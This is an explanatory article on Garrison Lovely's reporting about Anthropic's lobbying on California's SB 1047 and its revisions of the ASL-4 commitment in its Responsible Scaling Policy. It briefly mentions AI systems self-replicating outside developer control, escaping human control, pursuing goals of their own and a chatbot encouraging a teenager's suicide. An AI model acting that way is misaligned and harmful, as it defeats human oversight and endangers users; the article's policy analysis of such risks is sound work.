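# Garrison Lovely's reporting on Anthropic's lobbying and safety commitments

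## Who Garrison Lovely is and what he compared

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist in Brooklyn who writes about the economics and politics of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 and 2025 he reported on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and whose leaders warn that AI could become catastrophically dangerous. He compared those warnings with what Anthropic asked of California lawmakers, and a promise in its 2023 safety policy with the policy it was following in 2025. Most of this work is in three pieces: an article in The Nation on 15 August 2024, a follow-up the next day in his newsletter, Obsolete, and an exclusive in the newsletter on 22 May 2025. The pieces are part of a wider argument that voluntary promises from AI companies cannot replace law.

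### From McKinsey to AI

Lovely made his name with *Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower* (2023), a cover story for The Nation about his time at the consulting firm McKinsey. The firm put him to work first at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, and later at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Much of the story contrasts what McKinsey said it valued with what it did. The firm told recruits that they could change the world, and half of the practice cases on its website involved governments or nonprofits, but Lovely recalled hearing in training that such clients accounted for only about a tenth of the work. McKinsey also spoke of an "obligation to dissent", but when Lovely objected to the ICE project, he found that his options were to speak up in a meeting, ask to leave, or go to an ombudsman who could act only in exceptional cases.

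Lovely admitted that some details rested on his memory alone, because McKinsey's secrecy keeps nearly all of its people from talking to reporters. He had better evidence when he made the same sort of comparison for Anthropic, because he could work largely from documents that readers can check.

Lovely came to AI late because he held back at first, having no technical background, as he told Nathan J. Robinson in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview for the magazine Current Affairs. He changed his mind when he saw how much of the coverage either rehashed press releases or dismissed the technology out of hand. In January 2024, the socialist magazine Jacobin ran his cover story "Can Humanity Survive AI?" He wrote in Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that the story took him five months and drew on exchanges with three dozen people.

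That story includes a smaller version of the comparison he later made about Anthropic. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, implored Congress to regulate the industry. Altman was also lobbying in the European Union, where he threatened to pull his company out if the rules became too onerous, though he quickly withdrew the threat.

### His outlook

Lovely takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Lovely (2024) set out the argument in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*. If an AI system could do research as well as a human scientist, its owners would have a strong incentive to run an enormous number of copies, since each would earn far more than it cost to run. The copies could then design better AI systems, and their successors could do the same, until the systems far exceeded human abilities. Such a system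 could be dangerous even without malice, because people might stand in the way of its goal.

Lovely wrote that the idea was still far from a scientific consensus, and he quoted researchers who see no convincing evidence for it. He argued for acting anyway on grounds of probability, citing the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI would be something to worry about.

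He is also skeptical of a theory, popular among some critics of the industry, that big technology companies promote talk of extinction to hype their products or distract from present harms. In the Jacobin story, he asked why, if that were the plan, the heads of those firms had not signed the 2023 open letter on extinction risk. This matters for his reporting on Anthropic because if the company's warnings were only advertising, its lobbying against strict rules should surprise nobody. The comparison has force because Lovely treats the warnings as sincere, or at least as statements the company has to answer for.

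The Jacobin story ends with the line "it's capitalism versus humanity". Lovely contrasted trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable with civil society groups that want it to reflect values which often clash with profit. This is too narrow an account of why people build dangerous things, since governments with no shareholders have run arms races too. Lovely later said something close to that himself when he told Robinson that capitalist competition had driven many of the recent dangerous practices, but that the deeper driver was competition in general, including competition between countries. In the same interview he complained that the voluntary commitments governing AI in the United States had "no teeth".

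Lovely calls his current position AI reform. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Garrison, he quoted his book's description of the people who hold it. They think that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, is immensely powerful, and that the wrong people are using it for the wrong things. They expect no purely technical solution and look to governance. They also think that present harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicide, and possible catastrophes, such as a future system escaping human control, both come from organizations rushing out products they do not really understand.

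Lovely's book *Obsolete*, which shares its name with his newsletter, came out in September 2026 from OR Books and The Nation. It describes the leading AI companies as trying to make human workers unnecessary by building a machine that produces labor itself. According to the publisher's description, Lovely concludes that the only sure way to keep them from succeeding is to stop them. He asked for much less in his earlier articles about Anthropic, and it would be a mistake to read the book's remedy into them.

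Still, his outlook shaped what he went looking for. In the Jacobin story he quoted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who doubted that a developer's intentions particularly matter under intense competition. Well before he reported a retreat by Anthropic, Lovely himself warned in that story that the company, which had taken up to $6 billion from Google and Amazon, might see its mission give way to the pursuit of shareholder value. He had also taken a side on SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, Lovely wrote an article that Jacobin's author page, *Garrison Lovely*, introduces with the charge that the veto "puts us all in danger".

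### Funding and the size of the record

In his May 2025 exclusive, Lovely disclosed in Obsolete that the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, had funded him as a Reporter in Residence and had also invested in Anthropic. Its stake was small. Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought just under 50,000 shares from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that it paid $1.5 million, in a sale worth $884 million. In the announcement, Omidyar Network also praised Anthropic's commitment to transparency, accountability and safety. Any influence this connection had on Lovely would have been toward treating Anthropic more kindly than he did.

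Lovely also has ties that could bias him in the opposite direction. The newsletter's Obsolete page has a notice that a grant from JueYan Zhang, through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, partly supports the work, along with a claim of complete editorial independence. In the Jacobin story, Lovely disclosed that he had once volunteered as a local organizer in effective altruism, a movement that took extinction risk from AI seriously early on, and that he had received a grant from EA Funds for unrelated work at a New York news site. Readers who suspect that such circles reward alarm about AI have some reason to discount his judgments about what to emphasize, but the accuracy of his quotations and dates doesn't depend on those judgments.

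Lovely has published little reporting on Anthropic. Of the eleven pieces he listed under *Original reporting* as of April 2026, seven concern OpenAI and two concern Anthropic. Those two are the May 2025 exclusive and a July 2025 article, unrelated to safety, about a copyright suit over pirated books that could have bankrupted the company. Between October 2025 and the end of September 2026, Lovely named OpenAI in the headlines of four newsletter posts and Anthropic in none. He has not singled out Anthropic for sustained scrutiny, and his few articles on the company are not a full audit of its promises.

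### Anthropic and its safety policy

Anthropic's founders were OpenAI researchers who put unusual weight on safety and became disillusioned with Altman. They started the company on the premise that AI is dangerous and that careful people should build it. In July 2023, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a bioweapon can't be found in textbooks or through search engines. He said AI tools could already fill in a few of those steps, and that there was a substantial risk AI could fill in the rest in two or three years.

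Two months later the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on the safeguards it applies as its models become more dangerous. It was the first policy of its kind, and other leading developers followed with their own. In the versions that Lovely examined, the procedure has three steps:

- Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as replicating itself outside the company's control or helping a novice make a bioweapon.
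- It compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. One threshold concerns whether the model could "substantially increase" a person's ability to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- It applies the safeguards that match the result, and it holds the model back from release until they are in place.

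The policy uses numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In 2023 the levels graded models by risk. ASL-2 covered the systems of the day, and ASL-3 covered the next level of danger. Since October 2024 the levels have referred to sets of safeguards instead, so "an ASL-3 model" is one to which Anthropic has applied the ASL-3 safeguards. The company can apply them without having decided how dangerous the model is.

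This happened with Claude Opus 4, whose release prompted the May 2025 exclusive. In internal tests, it did better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not clearly rule it out, so it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards as what it called a "precautionary and provisional action". The safeguards included stronger security against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), separate AI systems that scan the model's inputs and outputs for weapons-related content, and a program that pays outsiders for finding ways around the restrictions. Anthropic could return the model to ASL-2 if later tests cleared it.

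Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and judges its own compliance. As Lovely pointed out in Obsolete, a breach carries no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation. Anthropic can also change the policy itself, with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposing changes and the board approving them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as independent and which can elect some of the company's directors. In 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause dangerous development, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

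### What would count as a gap

Lovely makes two kinds of comparison, which call for different evidence. He compares the danger a company describes in public with the laws it lobbies for or against, and he compares a promise the company once made with the policy it later followed. Neither comparison depends on whether he is right about extinction or capitalism.

A company can warn of catastrophe and object to a bill without contradicting itself, because the bill may be badly drafted or miss the danger in question. To show a gap between the company's warnings and its lobbying, a reporter needs its own account of the danger, a record of what it asked legislators to do, and an argument that granting the request would have left the public less protected against that danger. The argument is the hard part, because people who agree about the risk can disagree in good faith about which rules would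 reduce it. Asking for changes to a bill that the company supports in principle does not show such a gap. Neither does a commercial interest in the changes, though it is a reason to look harder. Stronger evidence would be a request to remove a protection that the company had called necessary, or internal messages in which its staff admitted that their amendments would weaken the law. For SB 1047, the content of Anthropic's amendments therefore matters more than the fact that it asked for some.

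A broken promise is easier to document. It requires the original wording, the event that made the promise due, and the text of the policy on that date. Lovely applied this test to Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The test depends little on motive, since a company can miss a commitment through oversight as easily as by design. Clarifying the wording or replacing a looser rule with a stricter one would not count as a breach. Lovely accepted that a developer may reasonably update its plans on new information, and objected only to treating the withdrawal of a commitment as a change of detail.

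The difficult case is a promise that the company formally withdraws before it falls due. Under its own rules, the company has not broken the promise, but anyone who relied on it has still lost what they relied on. Lovely's headline used the word "quietly" for the change. That claim needs separate proof, from what Anthropic published about the revision and how easily an outsider could have found it.

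## Anthropic's lobbying on California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and amended it repeatedly before Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Anthropic wrote to state officials about one version in July and another in August, and changed its position between the two letters.

### What the bill required

The July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. No known model was yet that large. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure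 or an AI system acting with little human supervision.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill said this phrase did not mean full or practical certainty. Developers could not release a model that posed such a risk. Each year a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and from 2028 an outside auditor had to check it.

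The bill also barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing workers who took safety concerns to the state. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would publish guidance that developers had to consider.

The attorney general could sue over any breach of the bill, whether or not it had hurt anyone. Anthropic called this power pre-harm enforcement. The fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later breaches. A court could order a shutdown or the deletion of a model only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat.

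### Lovely's claims in The Nation

Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, accused the whole AI industry of asking for regulation until someone tried to regulate it. He wrote that no major AI company supported the bill, which was accurate in mid-August. Google and Meta had publicly opposed it, OpenAI had just come out against it in the New York Times, and Anthropic wanted extensive changes. A Microsoft lobbyist told him the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Later that month, Elon Musk, who led the AI company xAI, endorsed the bill, as Lovely reported in The American Prospect.

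He also pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. Membership is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted, and Lovely did not report that the company had asked TechNet to fight the bill or tried to stop it from doing so. The two openly disagreed on one point within days. TechNet argued that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety, while Anthropic told Newsom that it doubted Congress would act in time.

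Lovely's best evidence was Anthropic's own "support if amended" letter, which he quoted. He fairly described its main request as a move from pre-harm enforcement to letting developers write safety plans as they saw fit, with liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. He also quoted a message from a researcher at an unnamed "top company", who said that safety colleagues there seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Because he named neither the researcher nor the company, the message cannot show what Anthropic's own staff thought.

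The article's most critical line about Anthropic is a quotation from Vox, which reported that the company's attempt to water down the bill was "a major disappointment to safety-focused groups", which had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight. Lovely's own description was milder. He called Anthropic "the most safety-oriented top AI company" and said its position was the closest thing the bill had to industry support.

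He was harshest on the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose partners he said had "brazenly lied" about the bill. They had claimed, for example, that developers would have to certify that their models could not be used to cause harm, but the text expressly did not require certainty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) also found that opponents had misrepresented the required level of confidence, along with the perjury and shutdown provisions. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) defended its opposition in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American leadership in AI. Anthropic made no comparable misstatement about enforcement in its letter. It wrote that the state could seek large penalties without any actual harm, which was true under the July text.

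### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill "in its current form". It would support the bill if legislators made all of its proposed changes, and might or might not if they made only some. It agreed with the bill's premise that AI could soon make catastrophes possible, and said the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk.

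Anthropic's main objection was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. The company had spent months writing its Responsible Scaling Policy, with its chief executive involved, and applying it to a product for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong standards and lock the industry into them. It proposed a deterrence model instead, in which developers would have to publish a plan but the state would not decide its contents. If a plan that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

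Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, releases it without testing whether it can help someone build a bioweapon, and no harm results. If the July bill or the developer's protocol required that test, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $20 million, or up to $60 million if the developer had broken the law before. The state could not have the model shut down without showing harm or an imminent threat.

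If a developer skipped a test but no harm had occurred, the state's power to act under Anthropic's proposal would depend on whether the test was in the developer's own plan. If it was, the state could probably still act, because the letter's detailed list of amendments kept pre-harm enforcement for "failure to develop, publish, or implement" a plan. But an earlier summary in the same letter limits such enforcement to making sure that companies publish their plans and don't misrepresent whether they follow them, which would not cover a developer that skipped the test and openly admitted it. Lovely's article did not mention that the amendments kept enforcement for failing to implement a plan.

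If the developer had left the test out of its plan from the start, the state could do nothing unless a catastrophe was imminent. Under the July bill, the attorney general could have argued that a plan without the test did not give reasonable assurance. The most important power that Anthropic wanted to remove was the state's ability to punish a developer for an inadequate plan before the plan had failed.

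Anthropic had a reasonable case for removing it, since a bad rule can take people away from useful safety work. But liability is a poor deterrent against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and no payment undoes mass casualties. It is even weaker for a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, writing that skeptics could, at their own peril, "choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in". That choice would also endanger everyone else. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher whose analysis Lovely used in his newsletter the next day, called Anthropic's line "jaw-dropping".

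### The amendments of 15 August

The day Lovely's article came out, Wiener's team published summaries of a new round of amendments. Lovely wrote in his follow-up that Anthropic appeared to have got most of what it wanted. The table compares the company's July requests with the text that the California Legislature passed two weeks later.

| Anthropic's request | Did the final bill grant it? |
|---|---|
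| Sharply narrow pre-harm enforcement | Mostly. Fines on developers for safety breaches now required actual harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek a court order over any breach. |
| Make the quality of a developer's plan a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, though the Government Operations Agency took over some of its work |
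| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes |
| Have developers publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the new division | Mostly. The attorney general could also ask for the full version. |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | No |
| Limit whistleblower protection to direct employees and to breaches of the company's plan | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, instead of 72 hours | No |

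Another change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which Lovely called a weaker standard. Cohen listed Anthropic's unsuccessful requests, which included requests about customer checks, whistleblower protection and making auditors optional. The July letter does not mention auditors. Cohen may have inferred that request from the narrower enforcement, since a developer that hired no auditor would have faced no penalty before a catastrophe. The final bill instead moved the first mandatory audits up from 2028 to 2026.

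Lovely reported that the attorney general could now seek penalties only after catastrophic harm or when the public faced imminent risk. But under the final text, a breach that injured one person or damaged property could be enough.

He thought the change to enforcement "sounds like it weakens the bill more than it actually does". He noted that he was not a lawyer and relied on Cohen, who expected companies' own lawyers to scare most of them into complying. The final text partly supports this view. In the example of the skipped test, the attorney general could no longer seek a fine, but could ask a court to order the developer to run the test. An auditor would also have to record the breach in a report, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version. Still, a developer that expected no harm could skip the test knowing that the likely consequences were a court order and some embarrassment.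 On this point the final bill was more lenient than Anthropic's detailed list, which would have left room to penalize a company for not following its own plan.

Anthropic gave Lovely a one-sentence reply for the follow-up: "We are reviewing the new bill language as it becomes available."

### The second letter and the veto

Amodei wrote to Newsom five days later, on 21 August. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain. It expected the compliance burden to be manageable and praised the requirement that companies adopt safety plans and be honest about them. It still objected to the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, the unclear role of auditors, the customer checks, the reporting deadline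 and the whistleblower rules.

In the letter, Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Lovely accurately wrote in The American Prospect that the letter came "just short of endorsing the bill", and he credited the amendments with addressing many of the company's concerns. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* later listed Anthropic among companies that had opposed the bill and lobbied the governor's office to kill it. Amodei's letter suggests otherwise, since he told the governor in it that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

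The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he said that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". Fortune (2024) reported that he also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Anthropic's objections were different, and Amodei had seen the bill's exemption of most smaller developers as a point in its favor. In the veto message, which the newsletter thezvi reprinted, Newsom endorsed "proactive guardrails" and agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He came closest to Anthropic's July letter when he called for rules with a better empirical basis.

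Neither of Lovely's two responses to the veto gives grounds for blaming Anthropic. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* is mostly behind a paywall, and its free opening does not mention the company. It argues that the industry did not want regulation and especially did not want to be liable for harm. In The Guardian, Lovely blamed Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and several congressional Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, and did not mention Anthropic.

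Lovely's account of the industry's motives doesn't fit Anthropic well, because Anthropic had asked California to make liability the center of the bill. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that SB 1047's core was liability for a developer that causes a catastrophe without having taken appropriate safety measures. By then, the bill he was defending had moved much closer to the deterrence model.

### Words and lobbying

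The case that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of its warnings rests mostly on timing. Amodei told Newsom in a letter that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. He also wrote that detailed rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two to three years. On those estimates, the danger could arrive before the rules. Anthropic argued that regulation should be adaptable in the meantime, with audits and incentives that don't prescribe particular methods. That position is coherent, but it leaves developers to decide how much safety is enough during the years when Anthropic thought the danger might begin.

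Even so, the documents support only a limited criticism, that Anthropic used its standing as the most safety-minded of the large companies to ask for a weaker law than many safety advocates wanted, and then withheld a full endorsement after getting much of what it asked for. The letters do not show Anthropic asking in Sacramento for the opposite of what it said in public. It had not called the power it wanted to remove necessary, and it put its reasons in writing. It also argued that a narrower bill would win broader support, and judged the amended bill worthwhile on balance even though many of its requests had failed.

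A year later Anthropic did endorse SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It required large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had wanted in 2024. Developers could be fined for breaking the commitments in their own frameworks. In its endorsement of 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington acted. Newsom signed the bill that month.

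The endorsement is good evidence that Anthropic would accept a binding law, and SB 53 closely matches the transparency part of its 2024 proposal. But in 2024 Amodei had also called for stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, because under transparency rules alone companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their safety commitments, but it doesn't require those commitments to be strong. Anthropic's summary of the bill doesn't mention liability for catastrophes, and liability isn't among the three later improvements the company suggested. Anthropic also contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier effort. That phrase fairly described its complaint about the July version of SB 1047, but Amodei had told Newsom that the amended bill left the details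 of safety plans to the companies.

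## The promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The same day, Lovely reported in an Obsolete exclusive, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Lovely, the company had not done so and had dropped the promise without clearly telling the public.

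TIME published an article about the new safeguards early that morning, took it down, and restored it at about 9:45 Pacific time, when the model became available. In the article, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modeling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

Anthropic revised its policy three times between making the promise and releasing the model, so testing Lovely's charge means comparing several texts.

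### What Anthropic promised

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic (2023) said it would not try to define every level at once, because the definitions would almost certainly not last. It would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Lovely quoted this sentence, which is vague because defining a level could mean describing the dangerous abilities, designing tests for them, or writing the safeguards they require.

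Anthropic was more exact elsewhere in the policy, where it promised to develop "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols" before first training an ASL-3 model. Warning sign evaluations are tests meant to show that a model is nearing a dangerous level. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the real danger, so that it could not become dangerous between two rounds of testing. With the ASL-4 tests ready in advance, the company would have known what to look for next.

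Anthropic had said it would define the ASL-4 tests before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests. Lovely first described the promise as a condition for releasing an ASL-3 model, which would have been a later deadline.

The policy's detailed commitments did not include writing the ASL-4 safety measures in advance, but two passages suggest the promise covered them. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that an ASL was primarily a set of safety measures, so defining ASL-4 would naturally include writing its measures. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2023) said the ASL-4 measures weren't yet written and added that "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3". Lovely did not quote that line, although it is the best evidence for the broadest version of his charge.

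### How the wording changed

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 15 October 2024. It redefined ASLs as sets of safeguards. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, the company would have to make a case, backed by tests, that a model was far enough below each capability threshold.

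Anthropic retained part of its promise about ASL-4. It wrote that it was working on the ASL-4 thresholds and would add them to the policy. It also said that it would assess any model that passed the ASL-3 thresholds against the ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it. In effect, this moved the deadline from training to deployment, and Anthropic did not list the change in the changelog at the end of the document.

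Anthropic explicitly withdrew the promise in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release of Opus 4. Anthropic wrote in the changelog: "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations". ASL-N+1 means the level above the one a model has reached. The company instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

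Anthropic argued that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels, so keeping the old commitment would add needless complexity. The new thresholds partly support this. CBRN-4, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, was expected to require ASL-4 safeguards, while AI R&D-4, which concerns automating AI research, required ASL-3 security. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic could not prepare tests for each higher threshold in advance.

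According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 safeguards while its latest model still did not need them, because it expected that models in the near future might. The company therefore knew that ASL-3 was close when it withdrew the promise, though the timing alone does not establish a motive.

### What existed when Opus 4 came out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force when Opus 4 came out. The table compares it with the 2023 promise.

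| Part of the promise | 2023 wording | Wording in May 2025 | What existed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities", before first training an ASL-3 model | Anthropic will add any further thresholds while it upgrades its safeguards | CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, the thresholds linked to ASL-4 safeguards |
| Warning sign evaluations | "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | No commitment to define them in advance; Anthropic must show, with tests, that a model is far enough below each threshold | Tests for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, but no detailed tests in the policy |
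| Written safeguards (from the announcement) | "our commitment is to write them before we reach ASL-3" | Due "at minimum before training or deploying any model that reaches that threshold" | A one-line security aim, with the rest left to "a future update" |

Anthropic had defined the thresholds by the time of release. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to a world-class state bioweapons program. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it sped up AI progress enough to fit two average years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Lovely's statement that the policy "doesn't publicly define ASL-4" was therefore wrong about the thresholds. It is unclear whether Anthropic met the original deadline, because it published these thresholds in March and the policy documents do not show when Opus 4's training reached the relevant point.

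The evidence on the tests is mixed. For AI research, the policy had an early checkpoint that tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Anthropic considered a model that fell short of this to be below both AI R&D thresholds, so the checkpoint worked much like a warning sign evaluation. The policy had no comparable checkpoint for CBRN-4. Lovely was right that the document lacked the detailed tests, but this does not prove that Anthropic had failed to prepare them. Anthropic had not clearly promised to publish them, and in 2023 it was already withholding its first work on bioweapons tests for ASL-3. But it had certainly given up the commitment to have the next level's tests ready in advance.

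The safeguards were the clearest shortfall. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards against both misuse and theft, but had not yet described them beyond saying that ASL-4 security would protect a model's weights from theft by state-level adversaries. The full safeguards were due before Anthropic reached ASL-3 under the 2023 announcement, but under version 2.2 they were due a whole level later, before it trained or deployed a model that reached the higher threshold. The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer organized the company's safety recommendations around ASLs.

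When Anthropic released Opus 4, it announced that it had ruled out the model needing the ASL-4 safeguards. It could do this without having written the safeguards, because the need for them depends on whether a model has reached the threshold. But outsiders could not yet judge whether the safeguards would be good enough or were likely to be ready in time.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had adopted the ASL-3 safeguards only as a precaution. This defense is weak because the 2023 deadline depended on a warning from tests designed to trigger before a model became dangerous enough for ASL-3, not on a final finding that it had crossed the line. Anthropic explained when it announced the safeguards that, under the 2025 policy, doubt about whether a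 model was far enough below the threshold was enough to require them. But Anthropic had replaced the 2023 testing scheme by then, so nobody can be certain that Opus 4 would have triggered the warning.

### Anthropic's answers and Lovely's changes

Before publication, an Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The spokesperson argued that ASLs now stood for increasingly strict safeguards and no longer required the company to define future standards in advance. This is only a partial answer, because ASLs had primarily meant safeguards in 2023 too, and Anthropic still said in the October revision that it would add the ASL-4 thresholds. The spokesperson also pointed to the past versions on Anthropic's website and defended the company's process for revising the policy.

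After publication, Anthropic contacted Lovely again to say that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. He added this reply to the article and noted the update at the top. He also responded that the original promise had covered warning sign evaluations, which the current policy did not set out in detail. He should also have corrected his earlier statement that the policy does not publicly define ASL-4. That statement remains in the updated article, a few paragraphs before the acknowledgment that the policy includes ASL-4 thresholds.

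Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but notes in his forum profile that his comments are his own, gave the bluntest denial. When a critic repeated the charge that Anthropic had not defined ASL-4, he replied, "This is false." Hubinger pointed to CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and said that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 for both before release and found that it was not ASL-4. He said the details were in the system card, the technical report published with the model.

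The critic apologized and retracted the accusation, explaining that they had only briefly checked the policy's table of contents and had trusted Obsolete's reporting. The correction was fair on the thresholds, but the critic remembered the original promise as covering only those, so the retraction doesn't settle whether Anthropic had kept its promise about the tests or the safeguards.

Lovely joined the discussion and accepted that Anthropic had specified the thresholds, but maintained that the company had changed its 2023 commitment. He also pointed out that one of Hubinger's examples, AI R&D-4, required ASL-3 security despite its number, while AI R&D-5 required ASL-4 security. Lovely was right about the labels, but the mistake barely weakens Hubinger's argument. A model that cannot do the work of an entry-level researcher is unlikely to double the pace of the whole field, so ruling out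 AI R&D-4 is good evidence against AI R&D-5. AI R&D-4 also required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own.

An Anthropic employee conceded in the discussion that the terminology was confusing, but said the company had not simply dropped ASL-4. Lovely replied that he had not meant to imply that it had. He told another reader that the change was minor compared with what some other AI companies had done recently. He was more concerned that a company could change its commitments at all.

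### How far "quietly" is fair

A reader commenting on the article in Obsolete asked for two clarifications: that Anthropic had replaced the old commitment with a new one, and that it had recorded the change in its changelog, though less explicitly on its website. The policy documents confirm that Anthropic did both.

Lovely's update covers only part of this. He acknowledged that Anthropic had discussed the change in a redline PDF, a copy of the policy with the edits marked, linked from its version history page. But the withdrawal also appeared in plain words in the changelogs of version 2.1 and version 2.2, the version his article criticized. The updated article also never mentions the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds.

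Lovely had a better case about the website. He reported that the main version history did not explicitly flag the removal. The critic who later issued a retraction had also noticed this, and said the summary there mentioned the new commitment but not the loss of the old one. The spokesperson referred to the October 2024 revision, but its changelog does not mention the removal either.

Anthropic did little to draw attention to the change, so "quietly" is fair unless it suggests that the company hid the change. Anyone who read the policy to the end could have found the change stated directly, along with the company's reasons.

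### The change that readers found

Readers also pointed Lovely to a different revision. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements shortly before the release, and Lovely called this "a more significant walkback". Greenblatt had raised the matter on 23 May in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025). He was referring to version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, eight days before Opus 4 came out. Lovely's article had mentioned the date of that version but not what it changed.

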